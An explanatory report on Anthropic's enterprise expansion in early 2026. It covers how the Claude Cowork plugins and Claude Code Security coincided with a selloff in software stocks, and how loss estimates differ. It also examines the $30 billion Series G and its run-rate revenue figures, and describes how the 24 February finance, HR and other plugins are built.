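# Anthropic's enterprise expansion after the February 2026 selloff and its $380 billion Series G

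## Anthropic, Claude Cowork and the February 2026 software selloff

Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, develops the Claude family of AI models and sells access mainly to businesses. In January and February 2026 it released several tools for office work. During the same weeks, investors sold shares of established software and data companies, partly because they feared that Claude would take over work done by those companies' products. Anthropic's backers still put $30 billion into the company on 12 February, and on 24 February it released ten more tools of the kind that had alarmed the sellers.

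Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance a stated public purpose against stockholders' financial interests. Its purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Companies file an S-1 with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, and Anthropic filed this one on 26 October. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes the filing's description of the company's products. The Claude Platform lets other companies' programmers build directly on the models. A retailer could use it to make its own customer service bot, for example. Claude Code is an agent for writing and changing software, and Claude Cowork is an agent for general office work.

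An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with several steps. For example, a chatbot can explain how to lay out a spreadsheet of travel expenses, while an agent can open the folder of receipts, read them and make the spreadsheet.

In early February Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, many of whom had first come for its programming tools, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (2026). Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) reports that businesses accounted for about 80% of its sales. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) puts its run-rate revenue that month at $14 billion. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company that took in about $1.2 billion last month can report a run rate of $14 billion even if it earned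 far less than that over the past twelve months. The $380 billion valuation is post-money, meaning it includes the $30 billion of new investment, so investors were valuing the existing business at $350 billion.

### Cowork and its first plugins

Cowork grew out of Claude Code. Anthropic explained in its launch post, *Cowork* (2026), that programmers had started using the coding agent for almost everything else, so it built a simpler version for people who do not write code. The software developer Simon Willison, who tried Cowork on the day of its release, had long regarded Claude Code as a general agent in disguise. Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January as a "research preview", an early version put out to learn how people use it. At first it was available only on Macs and only to subscribers to the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Subscribers paying $20 a month got access on 16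 January, according to an update to Willison's *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (2026). Anthropic added its Team and Enterprise plans a week later.

The user gives Claude access to a folder and sets a task. Claude makes a plan and carries it out, reading, editing or creating files as needed, and asks before any significant action. Anthropic's examples were modest tasks, such as renaming and sorting a folder of downloads or drafting a report from scattered notes. Cowork could also use connectors, which let Claude read from or act in other programs, such as an email account or a financial database. Anthropic warned from the start that Claude might misread an instruction and delete files.

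On Friday 30 January Anthropic added eleven plugins to Claude Cowork. A plugin is a package of instructions, commands and connections that fits Claude to one job or department. A sales team, for instance, could connect Claude to its customer database, teach it the company's sales process and set up commands for researching prospects. All the plugins were open-source, so any company could copy and alter them. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* lists ten that each covered one kind of work: law, finance, sales, marketing, customer support, data analysis, product management, biology research, productivity and searching a company's own documents. The eleventh was for making or altering plugins. In Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins*, Scott White, Anthropic's head of product for enterprise, said users could now "delegate entire projects".

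The legal plugin drew most of the attention. It reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic told users to have licensed attorneys check everything it produced. The technology was simple. In Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, Damien Behan, innovation director at the law firm Brodies, described the plugin as effectively a set of prompts that anyone could download and use with a different company's model. Investors worried more about who had made it. Start-ups such as Harvey and Legora already sold AI tools to lawyers, but the plugin put Anthropic in competition with companies that were its customers. Reinicke, Easton and Ren pointed out in *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market* that Anthropic builds its own models, while firms like Legora depend on models from developers like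 Anthropic.

### The falls of 3 February

The heavy selling came on the following Tuesday. Experian, RELX and the London Stock Exchange Group fell steeply in London before the American markets opened, and legal and data companies in New York and Toronto followed a few hours later. Among the well-known names, LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, fell the most, losing 19.7% according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database and the Reuters news agency, was down nearly 18% at one point, a figure many later accounts repeat, but it ended the day down 16%, as Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* records. RELX, the parent of LexisNexis, lost 14% and the Dutch publisher Wolters Kluwer about 13%. The advertising group Omnicom fell 11.2% and FactSet,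 which sells financial data, 10.5%.

Advertising and financial data differ from contract review, but Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, wrote in a note to clients that sales, marketing or finance might be next after legal technology. Jonathan McMullan of the asset manager Schroders, speaking to Reuters, cited per-seat pricing as a broader reason for the selloff. Most business software companies charge a customer this way, for each employee who uses the product. If AI lets a customer do the work of 100 people with 70, the software company loses 30 of its 100 seats, even if the customer is happy with the software and has not replaced it.

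The selling also spread to investment firms. Ares Management, KKR and TPG each fell by more than 10% at one point on the Tuesday, as investors worried about how much money these firms had in software companies, often as private loans.

Two days later, on 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which it promoted for financial research among other uses, and FactSet's shares dropped another 10%. The S&P 500 software and services index, which follows the large American companies in the sector, had its seventh straight loss that day. It fell 4.6%, Singh and Ahmed reported for Reuters. Thomson Reuters shares lost 5.6%, even though the company raised its dividend and its quarterly results were roughly what analysts had expected. Good results helped little because investors were worried about later years. Salesforce and ServiceNow, two of the biggest sellers of business software, had not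 yet missed earnings expectations or told investors that they were losing customers because of AI.

### What else was driving the selling

Anthropic's plugins explain the pattern of 3 February well, since legal publishers' shares fell first. They explain the whole slump less well, because it had started earlier. The S&P North American software index lost 15% in January, its worst month since October 2008, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Wealth Advisor's *‘Get Me Out’*. The Cowork preview contributed to that fall, as did Project Genie, a product from Google's parent, Alphabet, that creates immersive worlds from a text or image prompt and pulled down the shares of video-game companies at the end of the month. Goodman writes that Cowork's release did not rattle the markets, which may be true of legal publishers but does not fit the wider fall in software shares.

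Software companies were also reporting disappointing results. By 3 February, only 71% of the S&P 500 software companies that had reported for the quarter had beaten revenue forecasts, compared with 85% for the technology sector as a whole, according to Bloomberg. Microsoft lost the most, shedding $357 billion of market value in a single day in late January after its cloud business slowed (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Executives at Palantir, a data-analysis company, argued on an earnings call that AI had become so good at writing and managing business software that many software suppliers could become irrelevant. Fortune (2026) traces the argument that traders took up on 3 February to that call rather than to Anthropic's plugins.

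Some of the selling had little to do with investors' views of software. Investors had been moving money out of technology and into energy, industrial and consumer-goods companies since the start of the year, Singh and Ahmed reported, and traders who had borrowed to invest were having to sell quickly as prices swung. Gold, silver and bitcoin also fell that week, which the release of a plugin does not explain.

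Investors also worried that the big technology companies were spending too much on AI. Amazon said on 5 February that it would spend $200 billion during the year on data centres, chips and other equipment, and its shares fell more than 8% after the close, according to The National's *Major US stock indexes slide and crypto extends dip* (2026). Amazon fell on the fear that AI might not pay off, which is hard to reconcile with the fear behind the software selloff that AI might work too well.

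### How much the shares lost

Published totals for the selloff range from $285 billion to the $2 trillion in Edwards's (2026) *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout*. They differ mostly because they count different shares over different days. The $1 trillion figure in IBTimes UK's *Tech Giant Amazon Leads $1 Trillion Market Wipeout* reflects the worry about spending and covers a different group of companies. Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path*, used a fund of software shares.

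| Loss | Shares counted | Days counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | Software, financial services and asset management | 3 February only | Reinicke and colleagues |
| $830 billion | S&P 500 software and services index | Six trading days, to 4 February | ITPro |
| About $1 trillion | The same index | 28 January to 5 February | Singh and Ahmed |
| Almost $1 trillion | Software shares in an iShares fund | Seven days, to the start of 5 February | Ford and Reinicke |
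| More than $1 trillion | Very large companies tied to AI, Amazon above all | One week, to 6 February | IBTimes UK |

The $830 billion and the first $1 trillion are thus the same measurement, taken a day apart. Both start on 28 January, two days before Anthropic released any plugin, so neither loss can be attributed to the plugins alone. Later reports tended to omit this detail. By 24 February, a Reuters story carried by RTÉ, *Anthropic touts new AI tools weeks after legal plug-in spurred market rout*, was describing the $830 billion as a global selloff triggered by the legal plugin. Goodman applies the $285 billion to Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer and related legal technology shares over five trading days, although Bloomberg's original count covered three whole sectors on one day. Edwards's $2 trillion covers software companies in the first week of February. It is twice the index figure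 and hard to reconcile with the others unless it includes many more companies or a longer period.

$285 billion is the best of these estimates of the plugins' effect, because it covers the only day when the selling visibly followed them. It is probably still too high, because other factors were also pushing software stocks down that Tuesday.

### Security companies and IBM

Shares fell twice more later in the month, each time within a day of an Anthropic announcement. On Friday 20 February the company introduced Claude Code Security, which scans a program for weaknesses an attacker could exploit and suggests fixes for a person to review. Such tools usually compare code with a database of known kinds of flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026), but Anthropic's tool has Claude examine the code. It was available only to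 Enterprise and Team customers, in a limited preview. CrowdStrike nonetheless closed nearly 8% lower and Okta more than 9%, according to Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall*, and JFrog, which sells controls over the components that go into software, lost almost a quarter of its value.

Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* finds some logic in JFrog's fall, because agents threaten the specialised controls that JFrog sells. The other falls are harder to justify, since CrowdStrike does not analyse code and Okta, which manages logins, does not repair flaws in it. Investors still sold both stocks again on the Monday. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* puts the further drops at about 11% for CrowdStrike and 6% for Okta. CrowdStrike lost about 18% over the two sessions.

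IBM's shares also fell 13.2% that Monday, 23 February, their steepest daily drop since October 2000 (Thomas, 2026, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*). This time Anthropic had published a blog post rather than releasing a product. The post was about COBOL, a programming language more than sixty years old that banks, insurers and governments still run on IBM mainframes. COBOL handles an estimated 95% of cash-machine transactions in the United States, according to Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026), and fewer people understand it every year. Replacing a COBOL system used to take teams of consultants years, largely because they first had to work out what the old code did. Anthropic argued that Claude Code could do much of that analysis, and that companies could now finish the job "in quarters instead of years".

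If that is right, IBM's customers will need fewer consultants, and some may find it easier to leave the mainframe. But IBM had long sold its own tools for modernising COBOL, some of them based on AI (Fortune, 2026). IBM replied that translating the code does not reproduce decades of work fitting the software to the hardware it runs on (ITPro, *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization*).

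## The $30 billion Series G and what investors were told

On 12 February, eleven days before IBM's fall, Anthropic announced that private investors had bought $30 billion of new shares in the company. The sale was called the Series G because start-ups usually name successive share sales by letter. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the American investment firm Coatue led it. Lead investors normally settle the price and main terms, which the others then accept. The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion* lists five co-leads: D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, ICONIQ, Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and the Abu Dhabi technology fund MGX.

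Anthropic named thirty more investors, including venture capital firms such as Sequoia and Lightspeed, asset managers such as Fidelity and BlackRock, state funds from Qatar and Singapore, and arms of Goldman Sachs, JPMorganChase and Morgan Stanley. TPG also invested, nine days after its shares fell in the software selloff.

The $30 billion also included part of the money that Microsoft and Nvidia had promised in November 2025. Benzinga's *Anthropic Closes Funding Round Exceeding Its $10 Billion Target* puts their total promise at $15 billion, but Anthropic did not disclose how much of it went into the round. Both companies also sell to Anthropic, which runs Claude partly on Nvidia's chips and buys computing from Microsoft. Some of their investment would therefore come back as sales, which gave them a reason to invest that GIC did not have.

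### How the round grew

In December Anthropic signed a preliminary agreement to raise $10 billion, with GIC and Coatue putting in $1.5 billion each. Benzinga reported that by late January the total was between $10 billion and $15 billion. Anthropic then doubled its target to $20 billion. One investor said demand was five or six times the size of the round, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Poised for $20B Funding Round*, though investors tend to ask for more when they expect to get only part of their request. On 9 February, *Anthropic closes in on $20B round* (Fernholz, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the deal was in its final stages. The figure was still $20 billion then, but had risen to $30 billion three days later.

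Some of that last jump may come from a change in what was counted. According to iTiger's *AI Unicorn Anthropic's Latest Funding Frenzy*, people close to the talks had treated the Microsoft and Nvidia money as separate from the original $10 billion target. The final $30 billion included a portion of that money. If that portion was $5 billion, for example, the other investors put in $25 billion, still two and a half times the December target.

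Anthropic met the extra demand for the round by selling more shares at the same price. Reports in late January and Fernholz on 9 February both put the company's valuation at $350 billion, which is also the final valuation without the new money. Anthropic had settled on that price before it released the first plugins on 30 January, so the valuation cannot be a response to the plugins or to the selloff that followed. At most, the investors who joined in February saw the selloff and were still willing to pay that price.

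### What the investors got

The new investors' $30 billion bought about 7.9% of a company valued at $380 billion. The table compares this round with the previous one, the Series F of September 2025. The run-rate figures come from the announcements of the two rounds, the earlier of which is Anthropic (2025), and the share prices come from Forge Global's *Anthropic IPO*.

| | Series F, September 2025 | Series G, February 2026 |
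|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $13 billion | $30 billion |
| Value before the new money | $170 billion | $350 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $183 billion | $380 billion |
| Stake sold | 7.1% | 7.9% |
| Run-rate revenue | Just over $5 billion | $14 billion |
| Valuation as a multiple of run rate | About 37 | About 27 |
| Main price per share | $140.97 | $259.14 |

Anthropic's valuation roughly doubled in five months, but its run-rate revenue nearly tripled, so the February investors paid less for each dollar of current sales than the September investors had. The price of the September investors' shares rose by 84%. The valuation rose faster because it includes the $30 billion raised in February and the value of any other shares Anthropic had issued in between.

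Some Series G shares cost less than $259.14. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists about $501 million of them at $233.22, 10% less, and another $278 million at $20.93. Anthropic had earlier borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, often at a discount. The lower-priced shares probably came from those notes, in which case roughly $780 million of the $30 billion was not new cash.

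The shares also carried some protection against a fall in Anthropic's value. Forge Global lists the terms as a "1.0x" non-participating liquidation preference. If another company buys Anthropic, each investor can take either what it paid or its percentage of the sale price. A fund that invested $100 million, for example, would own about 0.026% of the company. If Anthropic later sold for $100 billion, that stake would be worth $26 million, but the fund could take back its $100 million. Ordinary shareholders would get what was left. Investors usually give up this right when a company lists on a stock exchange.

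Anthropic also allowed current and former employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of their shares that month at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. That money went to the employees and is not part of the $30 billion.

### Run-rate revenue and actual sales

Anthropic's main evidence was its run-rate revenue of $14 billion. Willison (2026) quotes Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter on how Anthropic calculates run-rate revenue. The company takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies them by 13, and adds a month of subscription revenue multiplied by 12.

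When a company is growing quickly, its run rate is much higher than its sales over the past year. Suppose it sells $1 million of software a month from January to September, then $2 million in October, $4 million in November and $8 million in December. Its sales for the year are $23 million, but its run rate at the end of December is $96 million, which is 12 times December's sales. If sales drop back to $4 million in January, the run rate falls to $48 million.

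Anthropic's own gap was smaller but still large. Its run rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, according to a later company statement quoted by Willison (2026), while its actual revenue for the year was $4.585 billion, according to Sacra. The $380 billion valuation was about 27 times its February run rate and about 83 times its 2025 revenue. Anthropic published only the run rate in February. Investors putting in a billion dollars would normally see private accounts as well, but the public did not learn the 2025 revenue until the autumn.

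Anthropic also said its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. The multiple depends slightly on when each year starts. Over calendar 2025, the run rate grew about ninefold, from about $1 billion to about $9 billion.

The $14 billion run rate from February proved too low as a forecast of annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and $16.3 billion over the first half, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), so it took in more than $14 billion in six months. Investors were right to take the February figure seriously, although they couldn't have known from the figure alone that growth would continue. Customers who pay by usage brought in 79% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and Anthropic later warned that many of its largest customers had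 no long-term contracts and could cut back or stop.

The $14 billion is harder to compare with other companies' revenue because Anthropic reports sales "gross". When a customer buys Claude through a reseller, Anthropic counts the whole payment, while a company that reports "net" leaves out the reseller's share. If the customer pays $100 and the reseller keeps $20, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $80. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* argues that this makes Anthropic look larger than competitors that report net. The effect could be large, since Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

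### Customers and Claude Code

Anthropic said that the number of customers spending over $100,000 a year had grown sevenfold in twelve months, but it did not give the number. The rise could have been from 100 customers to 700, or from 1,000 to 7,000. It had also announced nearly sevenfold growth the previous September without giving a count. It first gave one in its stock market filing, which reported more than 11,900 such customers at the end of September 2026, according to Sacra. That count is not directly comparable with the February figure, because it is based on what customers actually paid over twelve months, while the February figure used run rate.

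The same problem affects the number of customers spending over $1 million, which had grown from a dozen to more than 500 in two years. Anthropic specified that this was "on an annualized basis", so a company that spent $84,000 in its latest month would qualify even if it had just signed up. GIC (2026) dropped the qualification in its press release and wrote that these customers spent over $1 million "annually", and The Decoder did much the same.

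These figures also don't show how unevenly spending was distributed among customers. Five hundred customers at $1 million each come to $500 million, less than 4% of the run rate, so most of the money must have come from customers spending far more or far less than $1 million. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of 2025 revenue, or roughly $1.1 billion, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report on the draft filing. Losing either customer would have hurt Anthropic far more than losing dozens of million-dollar accounts.

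Eight of the Fortune 10, the ten largest American companies by revenue, were also customers. This is the weakest of the figures because a company counts as a customer whether every employee has Claude or one team is trying it, and Anthropic did not say how much the eight were spending.

Claude Code's run-rate revenue was above $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's total, and had more than doubled since the start of January. Business subscriptions had quadrupled over the same six weeks, and enterprise customers brought in more than half of the product's revenue. Anthropic also cited an estimate that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. A commit is a saved set of changes, which can be one corrected typo or a thousand new lines. The estimate does not cover private code, which is what most companies write.

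Claude Code's 18% probably understates how much Anthropic depended on programmers, because other companies also build coding tools on Claude and pay for it separately. In *Anthropic* (2026), analysts at the financial data company PitchBook argue that customers will not drop Claude Code just because a competitor's model scores better, since they have built it into the systems they use to test and release software. But the analysts warn that Anthropic's revenue would narrow if companies' spending on AI coding levelled off.

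Anthropic gave no sales or user figures for Claude Cowork or its plugins, the products that had alarmed software investors. It mentioned Cowork as one of more than thirty products and features it had launched in January. Its only measurement of office work was a test called GDPval-AA, on which Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score for tasks in fields such as finance and law. A high score suggests that the model can do such tasks, but it does not show whether companies will pay for them. The commercial evidence behind the Series G was mostly about programming.

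### What the money was for

Anthropic said it would spend the money on research, product development and infrastructure, which in practice largely means computing. The company pays for computing both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. According to Dina, it spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, or about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue, and had an operating loss of $8.06 billion. The February announcement did not mention costs or losses.

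Anthropic still had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, enough to cover two and a half more years of losses at that rate. Fernholz attributes its hurry to the cost of computing and to competition with other AI developers. Both would push its costs well above 2025's. A supplier asked to reserve billions of dollars' worth of chips also wants to know that the customer can pay.

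Later events fit that explanation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by late October Anthropic had raised about $141 billion in total, including a May round much larger than the Series G, and still had about $131 billion of it. So far the Series G has probably done more to back Anthropic's promises to suppliers than to cover its losses.

### Why private investors bought while public investors sold

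Investors paid twice September's valuation for Anthropic in the same weeks that others were selling software shares. Both decisions can follow from the same belief, since someone who expects Claude to take customers from Salesforce has a reason to sell Salesforce and buy Anthropic. eWeek describes money moving towards a small group of AI companies that investors saw as likely winners. Anthropic was not yet on a stock exchange, so investors had few ways to buy its shares outside the funding round.

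Expected growth also matters more than the size of the multiple. Anthropic's run-rate revenue passed $47 billion in May, and $380 billion is only about eight times that. An investor who expected that growth would have found the February price cheap. Investors in software companies were worried that growth would slow.

The two prices also formed differently. A shareholder who lost faith in FactSet could sell within seconds and push the price down, and traders who had borrowed money sometimes had to sell regardless of their view of the company. An investor who thought Anthropic was overpriced could only stay out of the round, which did not lower the price. A private valuation therefore mostly reflects the views of the most eager buyers. The $380 billion is good evidence that some large investors were very optimistic, but weaker evidence of what investors in general thought Anthropic was worth.

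Some investors in Anthropic also had money in software companies. TPG was one, and large fund managers such as BlackRock and Fidelity own shares in most big listed companies. For these firms, a stake in Anthropic works partly as insurance, since it should gain value in circumstances that would hurt their software holdings.

People could invest in Anthropic without believing that software companies would fail, though. Claude Code was growing by taking on programming work, which Salesforce and Thomson Reuters had never sold. An investor could have justified much of the price on programming alone and still expected both companies to do well.

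## The launch of 24 February 2026 and how the plugins work

Anthropic announced the ten new plugins the day after IBM's fall, at an online event titled "The Briefing: Enterprise Agents". According to Anthropic's *The Briefing* (2026), the event had an hour-long product keynote at 9:30 a.m. New York time and two smaller sessions. One session covered lessons from companies that had already adopted Cowork, and in the other, four Anthropic managers from finance, legal, sales and product showed how their own teams used it. Anthropic aimed the event at senior executives such as chief information officers and general counsels, whose support it would need to sell Cowork across a company.

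Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, began by admitting that the hype about business agents in 2025 had "turned out to be mostly premature" and that many trial projects had never reached everyday use. VentureBeat quotes her as blaming "a failure of approach" rather than a lack of effort. That explanation also suited a sales event. If the trials had failed because the models were too weak, customers might sensibly wait for better ones instead of trying again now with a different product. Jensen said Claude had changed how programmers worked in 2025 and would do the same for other office workers in 2026.

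Scott White, the head of product for enterprise, promised that Cowork would produce "polished, near final work", whereas earlier tools had produced drafts and suggestions. Bousquette (2026), in *Anthropic Pushes Claude Deeper Into Knowledge Work*, quotes him calling Cowork "a front door for work". He said that most office workers had until then copied text back and forth between a chatbot in one window and their ordinary programs in another, and that the new release would end that.

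### Results from three customers

Jensen presented results from Spotify, Novo Nordisk and Salesforce. All of the figures are the companies' own.

Spotify's engineers regularly have to make the same code update in thousands of separate services. After the company built Claude into the system they use for this, an engineer could start a large update by describing it in plain English. Spotify reported up to 90% less engineering time and more than 650 AI-written code changes a month, with about half of all its updates going through the system. The 90% figure is a best case, so the typical saving was presumably smaller.

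The drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude in NovoScribe, a system that writes the documents regulators require for new medicines. The company's staff writers had averaged just over two reports a year. Jensen said the time needed to produce a document had fallen from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, and that checking it took 95% fewer resources. The ten minutes probably covers only the writing. If checking a report used to take 100 hours, people would still spend five hours on it. She also said medicines were reaching patients faster. That is much harder to credit to the software, because clinical trials and regulators' reviews take far longer than the paperwork.

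Salesforce uses Claude for some of the AI features in Slack, its workplace messaging program. The company reported a 96% satisfaction rate for tools such as the Slack bot and estimated that summaries and recaps saved customers 97 minutes a week.

None of these results came from a plugin for Cowork, which was only six weeks old. Spotify's was a programming project, Novo Nordisk had built its own system with the help of Claude Code, and Salesforce had put Anthropic's models into a product it already sold. The results are evidence that large companies with capable engineers could build useful things with Claude. A company that wanted to give its accountants a ready-made plugin could learn much less from them.

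### What the panel said

Anthropic also invited three executives whose companies used Claude. Steve Hasker, chief executive of Thomson Reuters, was the most surprising guest, because Anthropic's legal plugin had helped set off the fall in his company's shares three weeks earlier. He said that AI tools were "in many senses ahead of the change management", meaning changes to procedures and habits to suit the tools. A law firm that can draft a contract in minutes, for example, still has to decide who checks the draft and how to bill for it. Hasker thought firms needed about another 18 months to catch up, which would take them to August 2027. If he is right, software companies' 2026 sales will show only the beginning of any effect.

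Sridhar Masam, chief technology officer of the New York Stock Exchange, said his teams were responsible for monitoring an AI model's behaviour daily after a project went live, because its answers vary. Conventional software gives the same answer for the same input, so a team can test it, release it and largely move on. The exchange had used Claude to build agents that could take a written request from its task-tracking system and produce finished code. Constellation Research's *Anthropic expands Cowork plugins across enterprise functions* adds that it also used Claude for auditing, regulatory filings and sorting news.

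The third panellist, Seth Hain, runs research and development at Epic, which makes medical records software. He said that employees who were not programmers accounted for more than half of Epic's use of Claude Code. That supports the reason Anthropic gave for making Cowork. Epic introduced AI to doctors cautiously, starting with a feature that summarised a patient's record and linked to the original notes so that doctors could check the summary. It added features that acted more independently only after doctors had come to trust the first one.

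Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, presented data on how people used Claude. In about half of American jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks had appeared in Claude conversations, compared with a third of jobs a year earlier. This measures how widely people had tried Claude and is only weak evidence of how well it did the tasks. McCrory said he had seen no evidence yet of widespread job losses.

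McCrory also said that an agent might fail at a company even with a good model, because Claude cannot use knowledge that exists only in a colleague's head. He called this "an organizational problem" rather than a technical one. Plugins are partly an attempt to deal with it, because someone has to write down how the company does the job.

### Which ten plugins

Reports of the launch give different lists of plugins. RTÉ counted "10 new ways" to use Claude in a business but described only some of them. VentureBeat named nine plugins, and Constellation Research listed the same nine plus a tenth for brand voice.

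The tasks in the table come mainly from *Anthropic boosts Claude Cowork with new plugins, admin tools* (Tarre, 2026). Remote OpenClaw's *financial-analysis* and *investment-banking* reproduce Anthropic's own descriptions of most of the finance plugins, and People Matters gives more detail on private equity and wealth management.

| Plugin | What Claude does with it |
|---|---|
| Human resources | Drafts offer letters, onboarding plans and performance reviews; compares pay with the market |
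| Design | Critiques designs, writes the text on buttons and menus, checks that disabled people can use a product |
| Engineering | Summarises team meetings, helps coordinate the response to a system failure, writes the review afterwards |
| Operations | Documents procedures, compares suppliers, tracks requests for changes |
| Brand voice | Studies a company's documents and marketing, then writes guidelines for its tone |
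| Financial analysis | Builds valuation models and financial forecasts, checks slides for errors |
| Investment banking | Reviews deals, prepares presentations for clients, keeps track of transactions |
| Equity research | Analyses company results and transcripts of earnings calls, drafts research reports |
| Private equity | Searches for companies to buy, extracts figures from large sets of documents, models possible investments |
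| Wealth management | Reviews clients' portfolios, looks for tax exposure, suggests what to buy or sell |

Half of the plugins are for finance, an industry that pays heavily for data and for people who put it into spreadsheets and slides. The January set covered a wider range of ordinary office departments.

Anthropic built nine of the ten. Tribe AI built the other, the brand voice plugin, which is probably why some lists leave it out. Five more partners made plugins that do not count towards the ten: Salesforce (for Slack), the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), S&P Global, and the sales software companies Apollo and Common Room. LSEG's plugin, for instance, prices bonds. Counting every plugin mentioned that day therefore gives fifteen.

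Anthropic also added thirteen connectors, which linked Claude to Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Docusign, LegalZoom, Apollo, Clay, Outreach, Similarweb, MSCI, FactSet, WordPress and Harvey. Apollo supplied both a connector and a plugin. Connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard, so a data company can build one connector and use it with any AI product that supports the standard.

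Reports differ on FactSet's part in the launch. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Links AI Agent With Tools for Investment Banking, HR* (2026) refers to a plugin made with FactSet, and RTÉ reports that Anthropic developed the new plugins jointly with partners including FactSet and LSEG. The Decoder's *Claude can now jump between Excel and PowerPoint on its own* lists FactSet and MSCI as suppliers of connectors, and S&P Global and LSEG as suppliers of their own plugins. The reports are consistent if FactSet helped Anthropic with a finance plugin that draws on FactSet's data through the connector. Shares in several of these partners had fallen earlier in the month, and some of them rose on the day of the launch.

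The new connectors mostly gave access to documents, messages and reference data. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, called the links to office programs a good first step but thought "transactional data" would matter more. Such data includes a company's orders, invoices and payments. An agent can read an email about a late payment, for example, but it needs access to the accounts to check whether the money has arrived.

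### Inside a plugin

A plugin is a folder of files, most of them plain text. *Knowledge Work Plugins*, which reproduces Anthropic's guide to the office plugins, shows the layout. One file names and describes the plugin, and another lists its connectors. Separate folders hold the skills, which are written instructions for particular tasks, and the commands, which a user can type to start a task. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude Cowork plugins to help users automate more tasks* (2026), a plugin can also include sub-agents, which are versions of Claude set up to handle one part of a job.

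According to the listing *private equity*, the private equity plugin has nine skills, which range from finding a company to buy to monitoring it after the purchase.

The financial analysis plugin has a skill for comparable-company valuation, which bankers call "comps". The method estimates what a company is worth from the prices investors pay for similar companies. Anthropic had released a version of this skill before the plugin (*Advancing Claude for Financial Services*). Remote OpenClaw's *Comparable Company Analysis* reproduces much of the skill's text, which reads like a memo to a new analyst. Anthropic tells Claude to find out who will read the valuation, what question it has to answer, and whether the user has a preferred format. Claude should then build a spreadsheet with visible formulas, so that someone else can follow the calculation. The skill comes with a sample workbook, and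 Claude should learn from its structure without copying it exactly.

One of the two ways a user can start the work is to type a slash followed by a command's name. In *Openclaw-financial-services fsi-fa-cmd-comps*, another developer's adaptation of the comps command, Claude first asks for the company's name if the user has not given one. With the February update, Cowork began to show commands as forms to fill in, which suits people who don't know what to write in a prompt. Anthropic later moved away from separate commands, and its guide *Knowledge-work-plugins create-cowork-plugin* now labels them "legacy".

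Users can also describe the task in ordinary words. Each skill has a short description of when to use it, and Claude loads the full instructions when a request matches. skills.sh's *comps-analysis* lists several of these descriptions, including one for competitor research with sample phrases such as "who are the competitors to X". Another skill values a company from forecasts of its future cash flows. A user who asks only "What is this company worth?" could reasonably get either that method or comps, and the two can give very different answers, so it helps to name the method.

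The comps skill's instructions set the order in which Claude should look for data. It should first look for a connector to S&P, FactSet or Daloopa, another financial data company. If none is available, it can use a Bloomberg terminal or companies' official filings. It should never use a web search as its main source. Anthropic marks this part "CRITICAL", but it works only if Claude follows it, because the text file cannot block a web search.

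Installing the plugin does not give a bank free access to this data. According to Anthropic's help pages, the company behind a connector may require a separate account or paid plan. Without the connector, Claude can load a skill but cannot reach the service.

The human resources plugin works the same way with simpler material. A manager can ask Claude to "Create a 30-60-90 day onboarding plan", an example from Anthropic's *Human Resources*, or use a command to draft an offer letter. According to skillmd.pages.dev's *human resources draft offer*, if the company has connected its personnel system, Claude looks up the salary range for the offer, checks that the position is approved and fills in the benefits. If the recruitment system is connected, Claude also takes the candidate's details from the application and updates the status of the offer. AIHR's *Claude for HR*, a trial by a training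 institute for human resources staff, found that Claude could advance a task as well as write text to copy.

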